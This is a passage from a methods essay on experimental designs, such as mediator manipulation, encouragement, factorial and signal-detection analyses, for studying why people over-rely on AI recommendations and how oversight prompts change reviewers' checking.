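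The example is exaggerated, but the pattern is plausible. Reviewers who follow prompts may already check so thoroughly that more time mostly makes them doubt faults they had spotted. Another minute would most help reviewers who rush, but they may be the least likely to take it.

### Holding an evidence panel open or shut

Imai and colleagues propose designs that study both links together and work best when researchers can observe and control the mediator. Suppose each AI recommendation comes with a closed evidence panel, which reviewers can click to see the documents behind the recommendation. Suppose also that when a recommendation is faulty, 20% of reviewers who don't see the approval prompt open the panel, compared with 60% of those who do.

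In the parallel design, researchers randomly divide reviewers between two experiments that run side by side. In one, they randomise only the prompt, and reviewers use the panel as they please. In the other, they randomise both the prompt and the panel, holding it open for some reviewers and shut for others. Suppose that the six groups accept faulty recommendations at these rates:

| | Without the prompt | With the prompt | Difference |
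|---|---|---|---|
| Reviewers choose whether to open the panel | 60% | 45% | −15 points |
| Panel held shut | 65% | 60% | −5 points |
| Panel held open | 40% | 35% | −5 points |

The total effect is −15 points. When researchers control the panel, the prompt cannot work by getting people to open it, so the remaining −5 points must come from something else. The indirect effect through the panel is the difference:

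indirect effect = −15 − (−5) = −10 points

This subtraction avoids the error in the causal chain because it does not multiply two averages. Suppose the prompt affects compliant and hurried reviewers only by changing their checking time. Its total effect is then −1.5 faults caught, and its effect is zero when researchers fix the checking time. Subtracting zero from −1.5 gives the correct indirect effect of −1.5.

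The method depends on two assumptions. One, which Imai and colleagues call consistency, is that reviewers make the same decisions whether they opened the panel themselves or the researchers opened it for them. This assumption could easily fail. People who choose to open a panel probably read it, while people who find it already open may ignore it. The prompt could then still lead some reviewers to read an open panel, and the calculation would count that as part of the direct effect. Reviewers who find the button disabled might also become suspicious of the system.

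Imai and colleagues stress that without consistency the second experiment provides no information about the mechanism, so participants should ideally not notice the manipulation. In their neuroscience example, researchers used magnetic pulses to reduce activity in part of the brain while people decided whether to accept fair or unfair divisions of money. Everyone wore the same apparatus, and nobody knew whether they were receiving the pulses. An equivalent for the panel might be to tell reviewers that evidence is unavailable for some cases, if that happens in their normal work.

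The other assumption is that the prompt and the panel do not interact for any individual. Opening the panel must change each reviewer's decision by the same amount with the prompt as without it:

Y(1, open) − Y(1, shut) = Y(0, open) − Y(0, shut)

This assumption might fail if the 20-second wait gives reviewers time to read the panel properly. Researchers can partly test it by comparing the prompt's effect with the panel open and shut. In the example both effects are −5 points, which is encouraging but not conclusive, because opposite interactions in different people can cancel out. Imai and colleagues describe an extreme population in which they cancel exactly, so the formula gives an indirect effect of zero when the true effect is 100 percentage points. In the brain experiment, the assumption looks doubtful because the pulses changed responses to unfair offers more than responses to fair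 ones.

Without it, the parallel design gives only a range for the indirect effect. To find the effect with the prompt on, researchers need to know how often reviewers would accept if they saw the prompt but their panels stayed as they would have been without it, open for 20% of reviewers and shut for the rest. With the prompt on and every panel shut, reviewers accept 60% of the time. Opening the panel for 20% of them could change that by at most 20 points, so the rate researchers need is between 40% and 80%. Subtracting it from the actual acceptance rate with the prompt, 45%, gives an indirect effect between −35 and +5 points.

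If nobody ever opened the panel without the prompt, the group with the prompt and a shut panel would supply the missing figure, and the range would shrink to a single number without any assumption about interactions. Researchers may therefore learn most about kinds of checking that people almost never do unprompted.

The parallel design can help even when the range it gives is wide. In the simulated population based on the immigration-news experiment, it narrowed the range for the indirect effect through anxiety to between 9.0 and 69.3 points, enough to establish that the effect was positive. The indirect effect with the treatment off was close to zero, and its range still ran from about −36 to +36.

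### The eliminated effect

Some political scientists use the same subtraction to support a more modest claim. They call the result the eliminated effect, the part of the total effect that disappears when researchers fix the mediator at a particular value. It equals the indirect effect only if there is no interaction. Otherwise it combines the indirect effect with the interaction, and the results do not show how much each contributes.

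Suppose half the reviewers always open the panel and the other half never do, with or without the prompt. The prompt lowers acceptance by 30 points when the panel is open, because reviewers use the wait to read the panel, and has no effect when it is shut. The total effect across all reviewers is therefore −15 points. If researchers held every panel shut, the prompt's effect would be zero, so the eliminated effect is also −15 points. Yet the indirect effect is zero, because the prompt never changes whether anyone opens the panel. If researchers held every panel open instead, the prompt's effect would be −30 points and the eliminated effect would be +15 points.

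*Ten Ways to Improve the Use of Statistical Mediation Analysis*, a guide for researchers studying treatments for young people, recommends a related method called a blockage design. Researchers block the suspected mediator, such as a change in anxious patients' thinking, and see whether the treatment still works. If the effect disappears, the guide counts this as evidence of mediation. But blocking the panel in the last example would remove the prompt's whole effect even though there is no mediation.

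An eliminated effect shows that the mediator plays some part in the explanation, either because the treatment changes it or because the treatment works differently at different levels of it. That is enough for some decisions. A company planning to remove the evidence panel would learn that the prompt would stop working without it, and would not need to know which explanation was right. A small eliminated effect is harder to interpret, because the researchers may have failed to control the mediator. If they only asked reviewers to leave the panel shut and most opened it anyway, keeping it shut would seem to make little difference to the prompt's effect.

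*Disentangling Causal Mechanisms in Conjoint Experiments Using Mediation* (Aklin, Goplerud and colleagues, 2026) adds another group of participants to separate the indirect effect from the interaction. In a conjoint experiment, people judge profiles whose features researchers vary at random. The profiles in this study were invented candidates for mayor, and about 4,500 people took part. One group saw each candidate's race, job, experience and party, then chose between candidates. Another group chose without seeing the party. The additional group guessed each candidate's party from the other details instead of choosing.

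Participants' guesses showed how much each feature changed their beliefs about a candidate's party. They guessed that 70% of Black candidates were Democrats, compared with 30% of white candidates. The estimated indirect effect of race through party was strongly positive among Democratic participants and strongly negative among Republican participants. The eliminated effect of political experience was positive, especially among Democratic participants, but its indirect effect was very small. Aklin and colleagues had predicted a positive indirect effect of experience because an earlier study had found an eliminated effect.

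To get these estimates, they had to assume that people who infer different parties from the same details do not otherwise differ in how they judge candidates, once the analysis accounts for their measured background. This assumption resembles sequential ignorability, which regression-based mediation requires, but here researchers can partly test it. They combine the guesses with the choices of people who saw the party, predict how people who did not see it should choose, and compare the prediction with the choices those people actually made. Among Democratic participants, the prediction was too high for Black candidates and too low for white ones, so the analysis probably overstated the indirect effect of race. After a correction, the effect was smaller but generally still statistically significant.

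A similar study could examine why people rely on AI systems that carry a label such as "approved by a regulator". In one group, some people would see the label and others would not, but each person would see a randomly chosen accuracy figure and decide whether to accept the system's advice. A second group would do the same without the accuracy figure. A third would estimate the system's accuracy instead of deciding. Nobody would answer both questions, so neither answer could influence the other. The design suits beliefs about facts that researchers can state on a screen, but it would be hard to adapt to a general feeling of trust.

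### Giving each reviewer both conditions

The crossover design tries to observe directly what reviewers would do if they saw the prompt but checked only as much as they would have without it. Each reviewer works through two periods. In the first, researchers randomise the prompt and record whether the reviewer opens the panel. In the second, they switch the reviewer to the other condition and keep the panel open or shut to match the first period. For example, a reviewer who began without the prompt and left the panel shut now sees the prompt but cannot open the panel.

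Suppose reviewers who start without the prompt accept 55% of faulty recommendations in the second period, when they see the prompt but their panels stay as they were in the first. Reviewers who start with the prompt accept 45% in the first period, when they use the panel as they like. The indirect effect with the prompt on is then 45 − 55 = −10 points. If reviewers who start with the prompt accept 50% in the second period, without the prompt and with their panels unchanged, and the other group accepted 60% in the first period, the indirect effect with the prompt off is also 50 − 60 = −10 points.

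This calculation allows the prompt and the panel to interact. It still requires consistency, though only on average, and it requires that the first period not affect the second and that nothing else change between them. People who have read the AI's error rate will probably remember it after the prompt disappears, which makes the second estimate unreliable. The first estimate is safer because it uses people who had not yet seen the prompt, although they may be more practised or tired by the second period. Researchers would also need different recommendations of equal difficulty for the two periods.

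To check for such problems, researchers can leave the panel alone for a random subgroup in the second period. If these reviewers behave like the people who met the same condition in the first period, carryover is less of a concern. Imai and colleagues also describe how to avoid carryover in a study of hiring. Researchers could send real résumés from Black applicants to some employers and the same résumés, under names typical of white applicants, to others. Each résumé would be tested in both conditions with its qualifications unchanged, but no employer would see it twice.

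### Encouraging people to check

When researchers cannot control a mediator, or when controlling it would be too obvious, they can encourage people to change it. In the parallel encouragement design, researchers run one experiment in which they randomise only the prompt, as before. In the other, they also encourage some reviewers to open the panel, for example by making its button more prominent, and others to leave it shut, for example by making it load more slowly. Researchers record what each reviewer does with the panel.

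The encouragement must affect decisions only by changing whether people open the panel, and it must not make anyone less likely to open it. Imai and colleagues consider a study of anxiety in which researchers ask people to write about something that frightened them. Writing might relieve some people's anxiety, and others might guess that the study is about something negative. Either would violate the assumptions.

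If the assumptions hold, the design gives a range for the indirect effect among compliers, the people whose use of the panel responds to the encouragement. Researchers compute the smallest and largest indirect effects that could have produced the results. In the simulated immigration population, the true indirect effect among compliers was 39.2 points and the range was 8.9 to 68.6. For the whole population, the range was 2.6 to 71.8, a little wider than the range from direct control.

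A crossover version can give a single estimate when the mediator and the outcome each have two values. After the first period, reviewers switch conditions, and a random subset is encouraged to repeat what they did with the panel in the first period. Comparing them with the rest, who get no encouragement, shows how many people changed their behaviour because of it. The estimate applies only to people who would repeat their earlier behaviour if encouraged and not otherwise, and it is still valid only if there is no carryover between periods.

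### Manipulating trust and manipulating checking

In 2010 the political scientists John Bullock, Donald Green and Shang Ha described three limits on what researchers can learn by manipulating a mediator. The manipulation may also change other mediators, it is informative only about the people whose mediator it changes, and effects vary from person to person. All three limits apply whether the mediator is trust or checking, but they weaken studies of trust more.

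Researchers might try to lower trust by telling reviewers that an AI system is right only 70% of the time. Reviewers will probably trust it less, but they will also have more reason to look for faults, because they now know that three in ten recommendations are wrong. Two reviewers with the same trust rating may still behave differently because only one of them knows the figure. Letting reviewers watch the system fail has a similar drawback, because they also learn what its mistakes look like. People usually trust a system more or less for a reason, and that reason can affect their decisions directly. Researchers also can't set everyone's trust to 4 out of 7, and they can check the level they achieved only by asking.

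Checking is easier to isolate. Software can open an evidence panel or keep it shut, and can log when reviewers open it themselves. If the evidence makes reviewers trust the AI less and they reject a recommendation as a result, that is part of the effect of opening the panel and does not bias the estimate. Forcing the panel open could still affect decisions in other ways, for example by suggesting that the researchers expect a fault. Opening a panel is also only a rough measure of how carefully someone checks.

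The second limit matters most when researchers use encouragement. A bonus for checking may appeal to people who need the money, while a brighter button may reach people who had overlooked the panel. *Delegation and Verification Under AI (2026)*, a theoretical paper, models workers who weigh the effort of checking AI output against the private benefit. In the model, paying workers to check has the most influence on those who check moderately well but had little reason to bother. Researchers who used such a reward in an experiment would learn little about workers who would check anyway or who would never check.

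The third limit is that people vary, which can reverse a conclusion, as the example of the compliant and hurried reviewers showed. Researchers can analyse new and experienced reviewers separately, but people within each group will still differ. The parallel design allows for this variation as long as, for any given person, checking has the same effect with and without the prompt.

### Changing the costs and rewards of checking

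*Explanations Can Reduce Overreliance on AI Systems During Decision-Making* (Vasconcelos, Jörke and colleagues, 2022) reports an early test of whether people rely on AI because checking it takes too much effort. Earlier experiments had generally found that explanations did not reduce overreliance. The researchers suspected that those explanations took about as much effort to check as the task itself. In five experiments, they asked a total of 731 people which of four exits led out of a maze. An AI suggested an exit and was wrong one time in five. Some participants also saw the AI's path highlighted on the maze, which made it easier to notice where a wrong answer crossed a wall.

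On the scale of the statistical model, the highlighted path reduced overreliance by 1.74 in large mazes (95% interval 0.89 to 2.76) and 0.92 in medium mazes (−0.31 to 2.08), and had no detectable effect in small ones. This fits the idea that explanations help when they save a lot of effort, although the intervals for medium and large mazes overlap too much to show that the benefit differed. In another experiment, 114 people solved large mazes for one cent per correct answer in one half of the session and 50 cents in the other, in random order. They relied less on wrong suggestions when the reward was higher.

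The evidence that difficult explanations work less well is weaker. Participants who saw the path written out as a list of directions were more overreliant than those who saw it highlighted. But Vasconcelos and colleagues recruited the written-directions group separately and compared it with participants from the first experiment, so people were not randomly assigned to the two formats. Overreliance fell to zero when the display marked the path in blue after it crossed a wall, but only 15 people saw that version.

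These experiments varied how hard checking was and how well it was rewarded, and the researchers inferred that people checked more. *Hallucinations in Organization-backed AI advisors* lists the maze study among those that measured reliance but not verification. Higher pay might have led people to check the AI's path, or to ignore the AI and solve the maze themselves. A company would need to know which, because only checking the path depends on the explanation.

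Vasconcelos and colleagues also tried to keep trust from affecting the results. They called the AI's answers "suggestions", gave it no human traits, did not state its accuracy, and gave participants feedback on their answers only during training. These precautions removed some influences on trust but did not hold it constant across conditions. During training, participants with highlighted paths could see exactly how the AI had gone wrong, so the highlighting might have lowered their trust as well as made checking easier.

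More recently, Holstein, Hemmer and colleagues (2025), in *When Thinking Pays Off*, tested whether paying people to think for themselves would reduce reliance. They start from a simple calculation. Suppose a correct answer earns γ, a wrong one costs β, and working out the answer takes effort worth λ. A person who cares only about the payoff will accept the AI's answer whenever:

AI's chance of being right ≥ person's chance of being right − λ / (γ + β)

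If a correct answer gains 5, a wrong answer loses 5, and the effort of solving the task counts as a loss of 1 (λ = 1), people would defer to an AI that was up to 10 percentage points less accurate than they were. They could understand the AI's accuracy perfectly and still overrely on it. A bonus for solving the task correctly without the AI can offset the effort exactly if it equals λ divided by the person's chance of being right, or 1.25 if that chance is 80%.

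In the experiment, 180 people had five minutes to classify up to 30 distorted images. They could accept the AI's label for each image or choose to solve it themselves. One group earned 6 pence for any correct answer. Another earned 3 pence for any correct answer, plus a 3 pence bonus if they had chosen to solve the image themselves. For a third group, the bonus was 6 pence but applied only to images where the AI reported low confidence.

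| | No bonus | Bonus on every image | Bonus when the AI was unsure |
|---|---|---|---|
| Accepted the AI's label without solving | 50.5% | 13.0% | 19.9% |
| Chose to solve, then gave the AI's answer | 17.3% | 45.4% | 31.8% |
| Correct answers | 64.3% | 63.2% | 65.3% |

The bonuses clearly changed which button people pressed, but their effect on independent thinking is much less clear. Some participants admitted choosing to solve images just to collect the bonus when they already agreed with the AI. Others who gave the AI's answer may have reached it by solving the image themselves, so the table does not show how many chose to solve only for the bonus. Still, a researcher who treated "chose to solve" as a measure of independent checking would have overestimated how much checking the bonus produced. This is an example of the first of the three limits, because a payment meant to increase effort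 also gave people a reason to pretend to make it.

Holstein and colleagues conclude that the constant bonus harmed accuracy and the targeted one improved it, but the evidence for both claims is weak. Each difference is about one percentage point, or a tenth of a standard deviation. With 60 people per group, a difference that small would normally give a t statistic of about 0.5, and significance requires about 2. They report values of 5 and 6, probably because their weighting treats the data as if they came from far more people. After random assignment, they also excluded people who twice failed a test of the payment rules, which were more complicated in the bonus groups.

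Holstein and colleagues also argue that the targeted bonus worked by directing effort to the right images, because accuracy rose significantly only where a bonus was available. But the gain over the group without bonuses was 1.3 points on those images and 1.0 on the rest, which is consistent with people trying harder on all the images. To explain why the targeted group completed fewer images, they used regression again and attributed about 26% of the reduction to mental effort, measured with a questionnaire after the task. This estimate has the same weakness as the regression analyses of trust.

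Experiments on individuals also leave out the influence of colleagues. *Modeling AI Overreliance as a Complex Adaptive System (2026)* simulates people who copy one another's use of AI. In the simulation, making checking easier does not by itself remove the social influence towards using AI without checking it, but letting people see others check can. The result depends on the simulation's rules, but it is a reason to randomise whole teams when reviewers can see how their colleagues work.

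Small changes in how long checking takes could also serve as the encouragement in a parallel encouragement design. Researchers would randomise the approval prompt and, separately, whether the evidence panel opened immediately or after a few seconds, and would log who opened it. A shorter delay gives people less reason than a bonus to open the panel without reading it. The results would apply to reviewers whose decision to open the panel depends on a few seconds' delay, who are also the people a designer could hope to reach by making the panel faster.

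## Experiments that add or remove parts of an intervention

Researchers can change the approval prompt itself instead of manipulating trust or checking directly. In *The Failings of Conventional Mediation Analysis and a Design-Based Alternative*, Bullock and Green suggest studying mechanisms by adding or removing features of a treatment, choosing features that should affect some mediators and not others. Researchers randomly assign people to the resulting versions and compare the outcomes. Bullock and Green call this implicit mediation analysis. The calculation uses no measured mediator, so every comparison is a total effect, and random assignment protects it from confounding.

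Freire, in *Lecture 20*, of a university course on experimental methods, illustrates the idea with a well-known American experiment on voting. Some households received no mail, and others received one of four postcards. Each postcard after the first kept the earlier content and added something:

| Postcard | Turnout |
|---|---|
| None | 29.7% |
| Encouragement to vote | 31.5% |
| The same, plus a statement that researchers are studying the household | 32.2% |
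| The same, plus the household's own voting record | 34.5% |
| The same, plus the neighbours' voting records | 37.8% |

The neighbours' records added 3.3 points, which suggests that people vote partly because of what others will think. The researchers could infer this without measuring shame or pride. However, they added the parts in a fixed order, so the results do not show whether the neighbours' records would work without the household's own. A factorial design answers such questions by testing every combination, but that isn't always possible. For example, Freire also describes programmes that pay poor families, sometimes on condition that their children attend school, and no family can face that condition without the payment.

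### The wait and the sentence as separate parts

To separate the effects of the wait and the error-rate sentence, researchers could randomly assign 100 of the 400 reviewers to each combination. Suppose they accept faulty recommendations at these rates:

| | Without the sentence | With the sentence |
|---|---|---|
| Without the wait | 60% | 57% |
| With the wait | 50% | 45% |

The wait alone changes acceptance by 50 − 60 = −10 points, and the sentence alone by 57 − 60 = −3 points. If the effects simply added up, the full prompt would lower acceptance by 13 points, to 47%. It actually lowers acceptance by 15, and the difference is the interaction:

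interaction = (45 − 57) − (50 − 60) = −12 + 10 = −2 points

The wait lowers acceptance by 10 points without the sentence and by 12 with it. Managers who kept only the sentence would lose 12 points of the prompt's 15-point effect, and those who kept only the wait would lose 5.

Managers can use these figures without knowing why reviewers responded as they did, which the figures don't show. The wait could affect reviewers by prompting them to check or by irritating them, and the sentence could lower their trust or make them more vigilant. The interaction is just as ambiguous, because reviewers who know the error rate may make better use of the wait, or two interruptions may annoy them more than one.

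Researchers can learn more by dividing the parts further. They could, for example, add a version that hides the recommendation and its evidence during the wait, so that reviewers wait the same 20 seconds but can't use them to check. If acceptance still fell to 50%, checking during the wait would be a poor explanation for the drop. If acceptance stayed at 60%, irritation would be a poor explanation. Either conclusion would still depend on a judgement about what each version changes, because a blank screen may irritate people more than a readable one, or give them time to reconsider what they have already read.

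Removing one part at a time can also mislead when the parts can replace each other. Suppose that either part alone lowered acceptance to 45% and that both together did no better. Researchers who compared the full prompt with versions missing one part would find 45% acceptance in every group. They might conclude that neither part matters, but if a company removed both, acceptance would return to 60%. The two-by-two design avoids this mistake because it includes a group with neither part.

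### How many reviewers an interaction requires

A two-by-two design uses participants efficiently when researchers want the average effect of each part. To estimate the wait's effect, they compare all 200 reviewers who had it with all 200 who did not, which gives −11 points. The same reviewers provide the sentence's average effect, −4 points. The interaction is harder to estimate because it is a difference between two differences, each of which uses only half the sample. With N reviewers in four equal groups and a standard deviation of s within each group:

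standard error of an average effect = 2s / √N

standard error of the interaction = 4s / √N

If s is 20 points, as in the earlier calculations for these reviewers, a sample of 400 gives standard errors of 2 and 4 points. The 95% interval for the interaction would run from about −10 to +6 points, so the experiment could not show whether the two parts strengthen or weaken each other.

For an 80% chance of a statistically significant result, the true effect has to be about 2.8 times its standard error. This gives the following approximate sample sizes:

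| Effect | Size | Reviewers needed |
|---|---|---|
| Full prompt compared with no prompt | −15 points | 60 |
| Wait, on average | −11 points | 100 |
| Sentence, on average | −4 points | 800 |
| Interaction | −2 points | 12,500 |

Detecting an interaction as large as an average effect takes four times as many people as detecting the average effect itself, and detecting an interaction half that size takes sixteen times as many. If each reviewer judged only one faulty recommendation, results would vary more from person to person, and detecting the two-point interaction would take almost 80,000 reviewers. A non-significant interaction in a study of a few hundred people is therefore weak evidence that two parts work independently.

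A company may not need to estimate the interaction. If it has already decided to use the wait and is considering adding the sentence, it can compare the wait alone with the wait plus the sentence. Detecting the five-point difference between them would take about 500 reviewers.

### Opposing arguments and a bonus

Researchers in scalable oversight look for ways to help people check AI systems that may have more knowledge than they do. Recchia, Mangat and colleagues (2025), in *Confirmation bias*, tested two possible aids in a two-by-two experiment. They recruited 192 people online, and each answered four difficult two-choice questions on contract law, evidence law, medicine and the grammar of Lojban, an invented language. Participants first estimated how likely each answer was to be right. They then questioned GPT-3.5, knowing that it was usually but not always right, and gave a final estimate.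 When the researchers had put the questions directly to GPT-3.5 before the experiment, it had answered exactly three of each participant's four correctly.

Before questioning the AI, some participants, chosen at random, read two AI-written arguments, one for each answer. The researchers also randomised who knew about a possible £6 bonus. Everyone could earn it if an AI that imitated their way of questioning did at least 10 percentage points better on similar questions, but nobody earned it.

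Participants who read both arguments got 73% of the questions right in the end, compared with 69% for the others. The planned tests found no significant benefit from the arguments. Participants as a whole got 71% right, while the AI alone would have got 75%. However, people who read the arguments moved less towards the AI's original answer. Given the average movement in each group, someone who began at 50% would have ended at about 74% with the arguments and 83% without them.

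In an exploratory analysis, the arguments improved accuracy when the AI's original answer was wrong (p < .001). The AI was wrong on only one question in four, so even a substantial improvement there would have had a limited effect on the overall score. However, participants who read the arguments gave less accurate probabilities overall, probably because participants who didn't read them deferred more confidently to an AI that was usually right.

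Knowing about the bonus had no significant effect on accuracy or on how far people moved towards the AI's answer. This is weak evidence about the effect of paying people to be right, because the bonus rewarded a way of questioning that an AI could copy. The experiment was also too small to show whether the two aids worked better together. With about 48 people in each combination, it had an 80% chance of detecting an interaction only if the interaction was at least about 18 percentage points, even if each person's four answers were independent. Recchia and colleagues also replaced participants who averaged less than two minutes per question, and having two arguments to read could affect how long people took.

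The researchers included the opposing arguments to counter confirmation bias, the tendency to favour evidence for what one already believes. Making people consider the alternative might reduce this bias, but the experiment randomised only the arguments. The arguments also gave people more information about the question and, by showing that the AI could defend either answer, might have lowered trust in everything it said afterwards. Replacing them with two arguments written by human experts would help to separate these explanations, since people would have to consider both answers without seeing the AI argue against itself.

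Recchia and colleagues base their conclusion about confirmation bias mainly on a second experiment, in which 106 freelancers each answered 48 questions over several weeks. They all saw GPT-4's answer to each question and then researched the question online for about 20 minutes. The researchers randomly gave some of them AI-written suggestions about what to look up, but these did not improve accuracy (73% correct with them, 74% without). After their research, both groups were more confident in the AI's answer, even when it was wrong.

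That pattern fits confirmation bias, but it could also occur without it. A non-lawyer's honest research on a hard legal question may tend to support the same wrong answer that the AI gave. To distinguish the two explanations, researchers would have to randomise whether people see the AI's answer before or after their research. If people who had not yet seen it tended towards the same wrong answers, seeing it first could not be the cause. Recchia and colleagues recruited ten people to research the questions without AI, and they got 73% right. But these people were not assigned at random, and the group is too small to settle the matter.

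### Taking the evidence out of a chatbot's arguments

An AI system that can argue persuasively might talk a reviewer into accepting faulty output, so it matters what makes its arguments work. Earlier experiments found that talking with a chatbot can weaken people's belief in a conspiracy theory. In *Just the Facts*, Costello, Pennycook and Rand (2026) investigated why by changing one feature of the conversation at a time.

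In their first experiment, 1,290 US adults each described a conspiracy theory they believed and rated how likely it was to be true, from 0 to 100. They then talked to GPT-4, which argued against the theory, and rated it again. The standard conversation lowered belief by 10.9 points on average. The table shows how much more (+) or less (−) belief fell when the researchers changed something:

| Change to the conversation | Difference from the standard version | 95% interval |
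|---|---|---|
| No evidence or reasoning from the AI | −7.2 | −11.4 to −2.8 |
| Warning that the AI will try to persuade | −1.8 | −6.1 to 2.5 |
| Instruction to the AI to inform, not persuade | +0.6 | −3.7 to 4.9 |
| Presentation of the conversation as a debate | +0.7 | −3.6 to 4.9 |
| Replies about half as long | +2.7 | −1.5 to 6.9 |

Only removing evidence and reasoning clearly weakened the effect. A second experiment, with 903 people and the newer GPT-5.2, tested whether the effect required a conversation. Belief fell by 14.6 points after the standard conversation, 11.8 after a single message tailored to the person's theory, and 1.4 after a chat about an unrelated topic.

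The results for the other changes are less conclusive than they look. Each comparison in the first experiment had an 80% chance of detecting a difference of 6 or 7 points, which is more than half of the standard effect, and a lower chance of detecting anything smaller. A warning that reduced persuasion by a quarter could easily have gone undetected. *Toward Meaningful Transparency for AI Chatbots* (2026), a study of 1,500 conversations on 60 issues, reports that disclosing a chatbot's persuasive intent makes it less persuasive. The interval for the warning in the conspiracy experiment is compatible with such an effect. Costello and colleagues also did not remove several features at once, so they could have missed features that substitute for one another.

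Even the clear result does not isolate the effect of facts. When the researchers told GPT-4 not to use evidence, it made fewer than one specific factual claim per conversation, compared with about 13 in the other versions, but it also used far more stories and analogies. In 91% of these conversations, its first message asked participants to think about people affected by the events, such as the victims of 9/11. These additions may explain some of the lost persuasion. Costello and colleagues acknowledge that the instruction also removed several things at once, including sources and precise detail.

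They also ran a regression-based mediation analysis, using another AI model's ratings of GPT-4's persuasive strategies. It attributed 11.1 points of lost persuasion to weaker use of facts and evidence, which was 69% of the loss it attributed to all the strategies together. That implies a combined loss of about 16 points, more than twice the difference between the randomised groups. Both figures can be right only if the instruction also made the AI about 9 points more persuasive in other ways. That is hard to believe, so the randomised comparison is the better evidence.

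### Using versions to estimate the effect of a mediator

Researchers sometimes want to know how much a mediator matters, as well as which part of an intervention works. Bullock and Green extend their approach to experiments that encourage changes in a measured mediator. Randomised versions of a treatment can act as instruments if they change the mediator by different amounts. As with baseline variables used as instruments, unmeasured differences between reviewers do not bias the comparison.

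This requires the exclusion restriction, the assumption that the versions affect the outcome only through the measured mediator. If the approval prompt works only through trust, and a point of trust has the same effect (b) on everyone, then for every version:

effect on acceptance = b × effect on trust

Suppose researchers measure trust before each decision and log how long reviewers spend checking. Compared with no prompt, they find:

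| Version | Trust (points) | Checking time (seconds) | Acceptance (percentage points) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Wait alone | −0.1 | +9.5 | −10 |
| Sentence alone | −0.4 | +1 | −3 |
| Both | −0.5 | +12.5 | −15 |

Dividing the effect on acceptance by the effect on trust gives b = 100 for the wait, 7.5 for the sentence and 30 for both. The three values should be equal if the versions affect acceptance only through trust and trust matters equally to everyone. The wait lowers acceptance far too much for its small effect on trust, so at least one of these assumptions must be wrong. A researcher who tested only the full prompt would have calculated b = 30 and had no way to see the problem from that number.

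Checking time alone does not fit either, since it gives −1.1, −3 and −1.2 points per second. But the two mediators together fit exactly:

effect on acceptance = 5 × effect on trust − 1 × effect on checking time

For example, this gives 5 × (−0.4) − 1 = −3 for the sentence. Freire notes that several mediators require several instruments that affect the mediators differently. Two versions would have been enough to calculate the two coefficients here, so the third provides a check.

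A good fit still doesn't prove that the exclusion restriction holds. If the versions that increase checking also increase irritation in the same proportion, the formula will attribute both effects to checking. If trust affects some people more than others, the versions can give different values of b even when they work only through trust, because they may change different people's trust.

*The Levers of Political Persuasion with Conversational AI* (Hackenburg, Tappin and colleagues, 2025) randomised instructions in a similar way, but in a much larger study. In three experiments, AI systems tried to change the political opinions of 76,977 UK adults. The AI randomly received one of eight instructions, such as to tell stories, appeal to the person's moral values or present facts and evidence. The instruction to present facts worked best, moving opinions by 10.6 points on a 100-point scale, compared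 with 8.3 when the AI was told only to be as persuasive as possible.

The researchers then counted the AI's fact-checkable claims. Across the eight instructions, each extra claim per conversation was associated with about 0.30 points more persuasion. The correlation was 0.76, but its 95% interval ran from 0.05 to 0.99. Random assignment prevents differences between participants from producing this pattern. However, 0.30 points is the effect of an extra claim only if the instructions changed persuasion only through the number of claims, and they clearly changed other things. An AI that tells stories differs from one that lists facts in more than its number of claims, and the facts instruction also made one version of GPT-4o less accurate (62% of its claims were accurate, against 78% with the other instructions).

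A later experiment gives another reason not to take the figure of 0.30 points per claim literally. *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue* (Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues, 2026) limited an AI to replies about as short and slow as those of champion debaters. Its claims fell from about 37 per conversation to 12, and its persuasive effect fell by 4.2 points. At 0.30 points per claim, losing 25 claims should have reduced the effect by about 7.5 points. Perhaps each additional claim adds less than the one before. The limit also made participants feel less understood by the AI but find it more human-like.

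An explanation of how an intervention changes people's attitudes may not explain how it changes their behavior. *Artificial intelligence can persuade people to take political actions* (Hackenburg, Hewitt and colleagues, 2026) reports two experiments, with 14,779 UK adults, in which AI systems asked people to sign real petitions. In the first, instructing the AI to give information about the issue raised support for the petition by 0.20 standard deviations, compared with 0.07 for other instructions, but signing rose by about the same amount (12 and 13 percentage points). In the second, giving information was among the best of eight strategies for increasing support but the worst for getting signatures. It raised signing by 16.2 percentage points, compared with 23.7 for a combination of all the strategies.

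## Telling better error detection from greater caution

An oversight intervention can reduce acceptance of faulty recommendations by helping people tell them from correct ones, or by making people readier to reject any recommendation. Researchers can often find out which happened from total effects, without measuring or manipulating a mediator, as long as participants judge both correct and faulty recommendations.

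The usual tool is signal detection theory, which describes how people decide whether something is present when the evidence is uncertain. *Effective Human Oversight of AI-Based Systems* (Langer, Baum and Schlicker, 2024) proposes applying it to oversight. Gaube and colleagues use it in their framework to describe how people monitor AI systems.

### Sensitivity and criterion

Suppose a reviewer finds some recommendations more suspicious than others. Faulty ones look more suspicious on average, but some correct ones look more suspicious than some faulty ones. The reviewer rejects every recommendation above a certain level of suspicion. Rejecting a faulty recommendation is a hit, accepting a faulty one is a miss, and rejecting a correct one is a false alarm.

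Let H be the hit rate and F the false-alarm rate. If suspicion follows a normal distribution with the same spread for faulty and correct recommendations, two numbers describe the reviewer:

d′ = z(H) − z(F)

c = −½ × [z(H) + z(F)]

Here z(p) is the point on a standard normal curve with a share p of the area to its left, so z(0.5) is 0 and z(0.84) is about 1. Sensitivity, d′, is the distance between the average faulty and average correct recommendation, in standard deviations. If d′ is 0, the reviewer cannot tell them apart. The criterion, c, is the position of the threshold relative to the midpoint between the two averages. If c is 0, the miss rate equals the false-alarm rate. A positive c means the reviewer is reluctant to reject.

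The results for the approval prompt, restated as rejection rates, give:

| | Without the prompt | With the prompt |
|---|---|---|
| Faulty recommendations rejected (H) | 40% | 55% |
| Correct recommendations rejected (F) | 10% | 18% |
| z(H) | −0.25 | 0.13 |
| z(F) | −1.28 | −0.92 |
| Sensitivity (d′) | 1.03 | 1.04 |
| Criterion (c) | 0.77 | 0.39 |

Sensitivity barely moved, while the criterion fell by about half. Under this model, the prompt made reviewers more willing to reject recommendations but no better at telling good ones from bad. Rejections rose by 15 points for faulty recommendations and only 8 for correct ones, but this difference is not evidence of better detection. A lower criterion produces it by itself, because more of the faulty recommendations lie just below the old criterion.

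If the prompt works because the 20-second wait helps reviewers find real faults, sensitivity should have risen. Reviewers may still have used the time to check, but if so, checking raised unfounded doubts as well as justified ones.

An experiment with only faulty recommendations would have missed all this. Researchers would see the hit rate rise from 40% to 55%, which is compatible with very different changes in sensitivity:

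| Correct recommendations rejected with the prompt | d′ | c |
|---|---|---|
| 10% | 1.41 | 0.58 |
| 18% | 1.04 | 0.39 |
| 30% | 0.65 | 0.20 |
| 55% | 0 | −0.13 |

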